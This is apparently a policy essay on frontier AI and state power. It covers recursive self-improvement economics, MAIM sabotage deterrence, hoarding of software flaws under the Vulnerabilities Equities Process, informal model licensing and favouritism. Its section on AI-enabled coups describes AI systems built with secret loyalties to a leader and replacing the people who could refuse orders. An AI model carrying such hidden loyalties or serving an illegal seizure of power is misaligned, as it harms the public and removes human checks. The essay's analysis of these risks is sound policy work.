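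### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead could grow if the leader's models helped it build the next ones faster. Amodei has written that, for this reason, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) attempts to test this idea by asking when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the developer added no more people or chips.

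The calculation follows one improvement around a loop. Suppose researchers make training 1% more efficient, so that the same computing power produces a slightly better model. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the model gains about 0.065 of a point. The better model then helps with research. If a full point adds about 15% to research effort, 0.065 of a point adds 1%, which eventually makes training another 1% more efficient. Each improvement then produces another of the same size. If a point adds more than 15%, the improvements grow. If it adds less, they shrink and the effect fades. In symbols, progress accelerates by itself when

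r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and c converts efficiency into index points. Cunningham and colleagues use r = 1 and c = 6.5, so e has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

The economists' rough estimate of e is 0.09. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding tools. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. With e at 0.09, each improvement would produce another only about 0.6 times as large. The economists think the engineers very probably overestimated their own productivity, which would put the true figure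 even further below the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain, because r was calculated by assuming that training efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grew tenfold each year. If that is right and research inputs only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But inputs have probably grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

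Some evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Both companies were describing their own products, and heavy use of a tool doesn't show how much it helps.

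Several limits could also slow AI-driven progress. AI can propose experiments faster than a company can run them, and by one estimate about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Some improvements have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. AI may also become very good at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as speeding up code, without improving as much at planning a military campaign. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive.

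Smooth progress so far is little evidence that AI's self-improvement loop will stay weak. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, improvements could begin to amplify one another before anyone saw progress speed up.

If two developers follow the same path four months apart, faster research increases the amount of progress between them but not the number of months. If training efficiency triples every year, a four-month lead makes the leader's methods about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. If research ran ten times as fast, the same four months would contain 40 months of progress at the old rate, and the leader's methods would be about 39 times as efficient. The follower would still reach that efficiency four months later, unless the leader had used the time to stop the follower.

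### Acts that a rival can't undo

A side that is briefly ahead can use its lead to do something permanent, as the US Navy did when it sank four Japanese carriers at Midway. With a better hacking model, a state could copy a rival's secrets, which the rival can't take back. It could install hidden access in foreign networks that remains after the original flaw is patched. It could also destroy equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that switches many digital thermostats on and off together, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

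A state that is able to do such things must also be willing to risk retaliation. The United States was unwilling to start an atomic war even when no other country had the bomb. A shorter lead also gives leaders less time to decide, which could make them give up the idea or act rashly.

### Decisive strategic advantage and sabotage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to achieve complete world domination. Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar idea, "strategic monopoly", and distinguish it from a lesser advantage that would leave nuclear deterrence intact. An AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure would be a lesser advantage, because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly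 would require removing that threat, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by building an effective missile defence.

A few months' lead in finding software flaws is far from a lasting advantage. The usual argument that it could become one relies on automated research quickly leading to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that weapons have always spread to other countries with the means to build them, that AI will spread even faster, and that a temporary lead brings minimal rewards.

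Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would act before a lead could become a lasting advantage. A state that built superintelligence could dominate all others if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone, including itself, if it didn't. Rivals couldn't rely on promises of peaceful use, but they could attack the project, because it needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide. They might start by secretly corrupting training runs and end by bombing buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it could deter states from trying for a monopoly. Even limited sabotage could matter, since a six-month setback would turn a four-month capability lead into a two-month deficit.

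The historical precedents for such attacks are mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, citing American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

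Critics have attacked several steps of the argument. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one. That would require the strong feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues did not find in today's data. States may still act because they fear such a loop.

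Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter states, because a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still slow a determined state, which would have to spend money protecting its data centres. They also suggest tying the threats to especially dangerous methods, such as fully automated research, so that a state could avoid sabotage by choosing a safer route. David Abecassis objects that automated research might succeed within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years by most projections.

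Rivals might also attack by mistake. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning that at least one side can always do better by changing its own strategy alone. If governments can't see how close a rival is to superintelligence, each may decide to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous but blame the race itself, and they recommend inspections and agreed steps of escalation.

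Other analysts would rather make the race less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict through greater resilience, so that a state could lose the race without expecting disaster. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) adds mutual restraint and assurances. A country that has fixed the security flaws in its power grid and water systems has less reason to panic about a rival's new model, so early access for defence could help.

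Thirty days of government access before release would probably not look like a bid for domination. But giving the military exclusive early access to every important model might look like one, especially since an enduring advantage is a stated goal of the US memorandum of June 2026.

### Defensive and offensive leads

A state with a temporary lead can use the same model to protect its own systems or to attack another's. Defensive gains can outlast the lead. If an American utility fixes a flaw in March and a rival gets an equivalent model in July, the flaw is still fixed. Offensive gains tend to decay, because if the United States instead keeps a list of 50 flaws in the rival's networks, the rival can use its own model in July to find and patch them. A state that expects a short lead therefore has good reason to use it to fix its own systems.

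An offensive lead can also leave lasting gains, such as stolen secrets and destroyed power transformers. Offense and defense conflict when both countries run the same software, because a state can't both patch a flaw and save it for an attack.

Defence can also look like preparation for attack. A country that no longer fears cyberattacks on its own power grid can attack another country's grid at less risk to itself. Hendrycks and colleagues class a perfect missile shield as a superweapon for the same reason, although it would only intercept missiles. A rival that saw the United States repairing its infrastructure quickly and in secret would have to guess whether the purpose was only defensive.

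## What are the risks of giving the state privileged access?

Officials who get a dangerous new model early can use the lead to get the flaws it finds fixed. They could also keep those flaws secret for spying, and thieves could then steal them. In one well-documented case, an agency kept a flaw and then lost control of it. Officials could also use their control over access to reward or punish companies. The risk that exclusive AI could help a president escape constitutional limits is still mostly theoretical.

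### Keeping flaws for espionage

An agency that finds a flaw in a product such as Windows has to choose between getting it fixed and keeping it secret to use for spying. The United States makes this choice through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. Officials developed the process in 2008 and 2009, and the White House published its charter in November 2017.

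The US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known (Wiley, *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*). The agency that finds a flaw sends a description to a secretariat run by the NSA (Inside Privacy, *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*). A board drawn from many agencies then decides whether to tell the vendor or temporarily restrict the information (Balch & Bingham, *White House Announces Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*). The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews that decision once a year.

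Rob Joyce, then the White House cyber coordinator, defended keeping some software flaws secret. *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017) quotes his argument that the government needs them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". His argument is serious because an agency that disclosed every flaw would find it harder to spy on the hackers preparing to attack American power grids.

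The case against privileged access usually starts with EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The NSA knew of the flaw for several years without telling Microsoft. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of NSA hacking tools. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned it, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. In June Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that also destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House published the VEP charter later that year amid concern about these losses, according to The Washington Times (2017).

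Slow patching was also to blame, because the patch was 59 days old when WannaCry struck. An older estimate for critical flaws has half of the remaining vulnerable machines being patched every 55 days. At that rate, about 52% would have been patched by the time of the attack, or more than 99% if the NSA had told Microsoft a year earlier. Some machines never get patches, so the true figure would have been lower, but the extra year would still have protected many of the victims.

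Keeping a flaw is safest when nobody else is likely to find it. If the chance that someone else finds it is p each month, the chance that it is still secret after t months is

(1 − p)^t.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of secret flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris put the yearly rate at 15% to 20% in another 2017 paper. AI could push this rate much higher. If outsiders found 10% of the remaining secret flaws each month, which is only an assumption, they would have found about 72% by the board's yearly review.

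Che argues in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* that this change is already happening, and that an educated AI user can now find the kinds of flaws governments used to hoard. In August 2026, researchers used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. The fix took until late October, and Amazon caught someone trying to exploit the flaw days before the announcement.

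The same case suggests that a spy agency may lose less by disclosing a flaw than it fears. A week after the announcement, the United States had patched over a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4%. An American agency could have kept using the flaw against most Chinese targets for a while after telling everyone about it.

The new arrangement gives the NSA more chances to keep flaws secret, because the agency gets early access to both covered models and the clearinghouse's flaw reports. If its staff find 200 flaws in a router that American companies also use, the VEP should apply. But the VEP charter makes exceptions for agreements with outside partners, and the order calls for confidentiality terms with developers, so a loosely worded term could exempt those flaws from the normal review. When a company reports a flaw to the clearinghouse, the vendor will normally learn of it too,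 but the NSA may see it months before customers have a patch.

The NSA publicly pressed for repairs in the autumn of 2026. On 21 October it advised organisations that couldn't fix the PHP flaws at once to take their websites offline, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. In December it also urged operators to replace weak cryptography. But other people had found and reported these weaknesses, so we can't infer from the warnings what the agency would do with a flaw that only it knew about.

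The number of flaws will also strain the VEP. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 to open-source maintainers. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that AI will produce so many vulnerabilities that the process has to change. One option is to send every flaw found with an early-access model to the software's vendor within a week unless the board votes to keep it secret. The NSA would lose some useful tools, but a rival would probably have found many of the same flaws with its own model soon afterwards.

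Such a rule would have to cover contractors too. In August, Trump set up a programme that lets vetted private companies spy on and disrupt foreign networks under federal supervision. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* attributes the policy partly to a perceived need to exploit zero-days in real time. Those companies would have their own reasons to want flaws left unfixed.

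### Licensing without a law

The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argued in August that the government had created one in practice. In his view, the June shutdown of Anthropic's models showed other developers what might happen to them, and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol soon followed. Altman called the limit "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch, and Axios later reported that the administration had given "the green light" to a wider release. Conner concludes that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it, although Congress has passed no law giving the government that power.

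Some people who favour more government access to AI agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

An agency that makes an ordinary regulation has to publish a draft, consider comments and defend the final rule in court if somebody sues. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass this process. A developer that delays a launch because an official asked has no rule to challenge. Outsiders also can't see what officials are asking for. In October Conner listed several questions left open by the unpublished framework, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to that question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models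 before release.

The administration responds that participation is voluntary. Hiding the capability tests from adversaries is reasonable, but when the White House announced in August that the framework was finished, it would not even disclose who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

Altman told Axios in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that this had been "productive", CBS News reported. But a company that needs officials' goodwill for its next launch has a reason to praise the review. Better evidence would be a developer that refused the review, released its model and suffered no consequences. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened, because neither the government nor the company has to disclose whether a model went through review.

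Conner's argument fits the events of June well but is less convincing for the autumn, when OpenAI and Anthropic held back models because of their own safety concerns. He also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The government's leverage came from export controls, which exist separately from the order, so publishing the framework would not remove that leverage. Conner thinks Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule him. This would openly create a form of emergency licensing, but companies could contest the decisions.

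### Favouring and punishing companies

Officials who choose the first users of a model can help their friends and hurt their critics. Conner imagines the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. He also imagines it blocking one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

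There is better evidence that the government has punished a company than that it has favoured one. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's action against Anthropic was retaliation, although an appeals court upheld the action under a different law. Conner points out that OpenAI signed its contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. That is weak evidence of favouritism, since an agency that drops one supplier has to buy from another.

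The evidence that bias against Anthropic has shaped early access is mixed. Officials limited both OpenAI's and Anthropic's launches, lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, and let both companies comment on the draft framework. They would probably have acted differently if their main aim had been to ruin Anthropic. But Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach in June as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules", and bias is hard to detect without clear rules to compare decisions with.

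The secrecy also helps large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these companies had read the framework by September, while most open-source developers had been left out of the preview. A company that knows the rules can plan its launch around a 30-day review. Open-weight developers may lose little, because the framework doesn't restrict their models after release, but a small company with a closed model could be at a real disadvantage. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

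The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners by their function. For example, NIST could admit any company whose controllers run in more than 100 water plants. No political party's committee would meet that criterion. Officials could still apply the criteria unfairly, but a company they refused could cite the published criteria to a court or a journalist.

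### Theft from a central store

The Shadow Brokers could publish EternalBlue because the NSA had lost control of it. The new arrangement gives thieves more to steal, since government reviewers handle unreleased models and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse collects reports of unfixed flaws. The Congressional Research Service says that companies in the voluntary programme may also face probing questions about a model's design, training data and test results. A thief who obtained the answers could learn something about how to build such a model, as well as how to use it in attacks.

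Civilian agencies are targets too. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything, but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen the assessments.

How much a thief could take depends partly on how quickly people fix the flaws. If r reports arrive each month and each flaw takes w months to fix, the store will hold about

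r × w

unfixed flaws. With 1,000 reports a month and an average of four months to a fix, that is 4,000 flaws. Cutting the repair time to two months would halve the number.

Supporters of a central store can reply that developers, reviewers and vendors already hold the same reports, sometimes on less secure systems, and that a shared list prevents duplicate work. These are good arguments for a clearinghouse, but a central copy still gives attackers another target, with reports of flaws from many companies in one place.

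The clearinghouse could limit the damage by leaving working exploits with whoever wrote them and deleting the details of a flaw once most users have installed the patch. Government testers could use models on the developer's servers, which would avoid creating another copy of the weights. An intelligence agency would probably object, because the developer could see its queries.

### Escaping checks on executive power

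Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working. Any of them can refuse or warn the public. AI that could do their jobs would make the leader less dependent on them.

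A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. If each person involved has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others, a plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AI reduces the number needed to 20, the chance rises to 82%.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people later use, perhaps in an army. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is better than human experts at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Privileged state access increases the third risk most, because the president's staff could have a model that Congress, the courts and the opposition did not.

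Thirty days of access to a model in a monitored test environment falls far short of this, and most of the argument concerns AI that outperforms experts in several such fields. But a model that is good at hacking could already help an executive read opponents' messages or identify a journalist's source. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance was one cause of their 2026 dispute.

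A government might not keep such an advantage for long. In October 2026, open-weight models were only six or seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so a president's opponents might soon have similar models. But that would not help them if the president had already used those months to take control of the courts or cancel an election.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that institutions take decades to absorb a powerful technology. The paper isn't a reply to the coup argument, but if institutions do adapt that slowly, no president could quickly replace an army or a civil service with AI. Spying on opponents would require much less reorganisation, so the paper is less reassuring about surveillance than about a military takeover.

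Davidson and his colleagues want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, but that would give thieves more places to steal them from. Keeping the government out wouldn't solve the problem either, because the developer's executives would then have exclusive access, which also worries the three researchers. A compromise would be to give Congress's technical staff the same model at the same time as the Pentagon gets it.

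### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it would change | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants could challenge unequal treatment | Unfair decisions on borderline cases |
| Fixed expiry dates | Officials would have to justify extending a restriction | Use of flaws that officials had already found |
| Duty to disclose flaws | Vendors could start repairs sooner | Misuse of the exceptions |
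| Reports to the legislature | Elected members could question secret decisions | False or incomplete figures from the agencies |
| Outside auditors | Somebody independent could check those figures | Officials ignoring the findings |

A duty to disclose flaws would probably do the most good for ordinary users, because it leads directly to repairs. Published criteria would mainly help companies, and would do the government little harm if the capability tests stayed secret.

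Expiry dates would also be practical. The order limits the government's first look at a model to 30 days, but sets no limit on how long agencies may keep the flaws they find. Lutnick's June letter also set no end date for the list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5. The holds that month lasted 13 to 19 days, so a 14-day limit that officials could renew once, with written reasons, would have been long enough for all of them.

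Congress already receives yearly reports on the VEP under a 2019 law. It could ask for similar figures on early access, such as how many flaws agencies found with unreleased models, how many they disclosed and how long they kept the rest secret. Members couldn't discuss classified details in public, and they would depend on the agencies to count honestly.

Auditors under the White House accord of 29 September examine the companies' controls, so they couldn't check this. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* objects that the accord leaves unclear when and how the government may intervene. The accord also sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and companies don't have to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

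The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to assess models alongside the NSA. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services after an outside assessment. The federation thinks the extra time and cost would be manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. The centres could catch a mistake about whether a model is dangerous enough to be covered, but they wouldn't see how officials used the model afterwards.

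An agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could examine that use. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. The unpublished framework reportedly requires detailed logs of who uses each model. The inspector general could compare those logs with the reports vendors received. If the logs showed 200 confirmed flaws and vendors had heard about only 150, the agency would have to explain the other 50.
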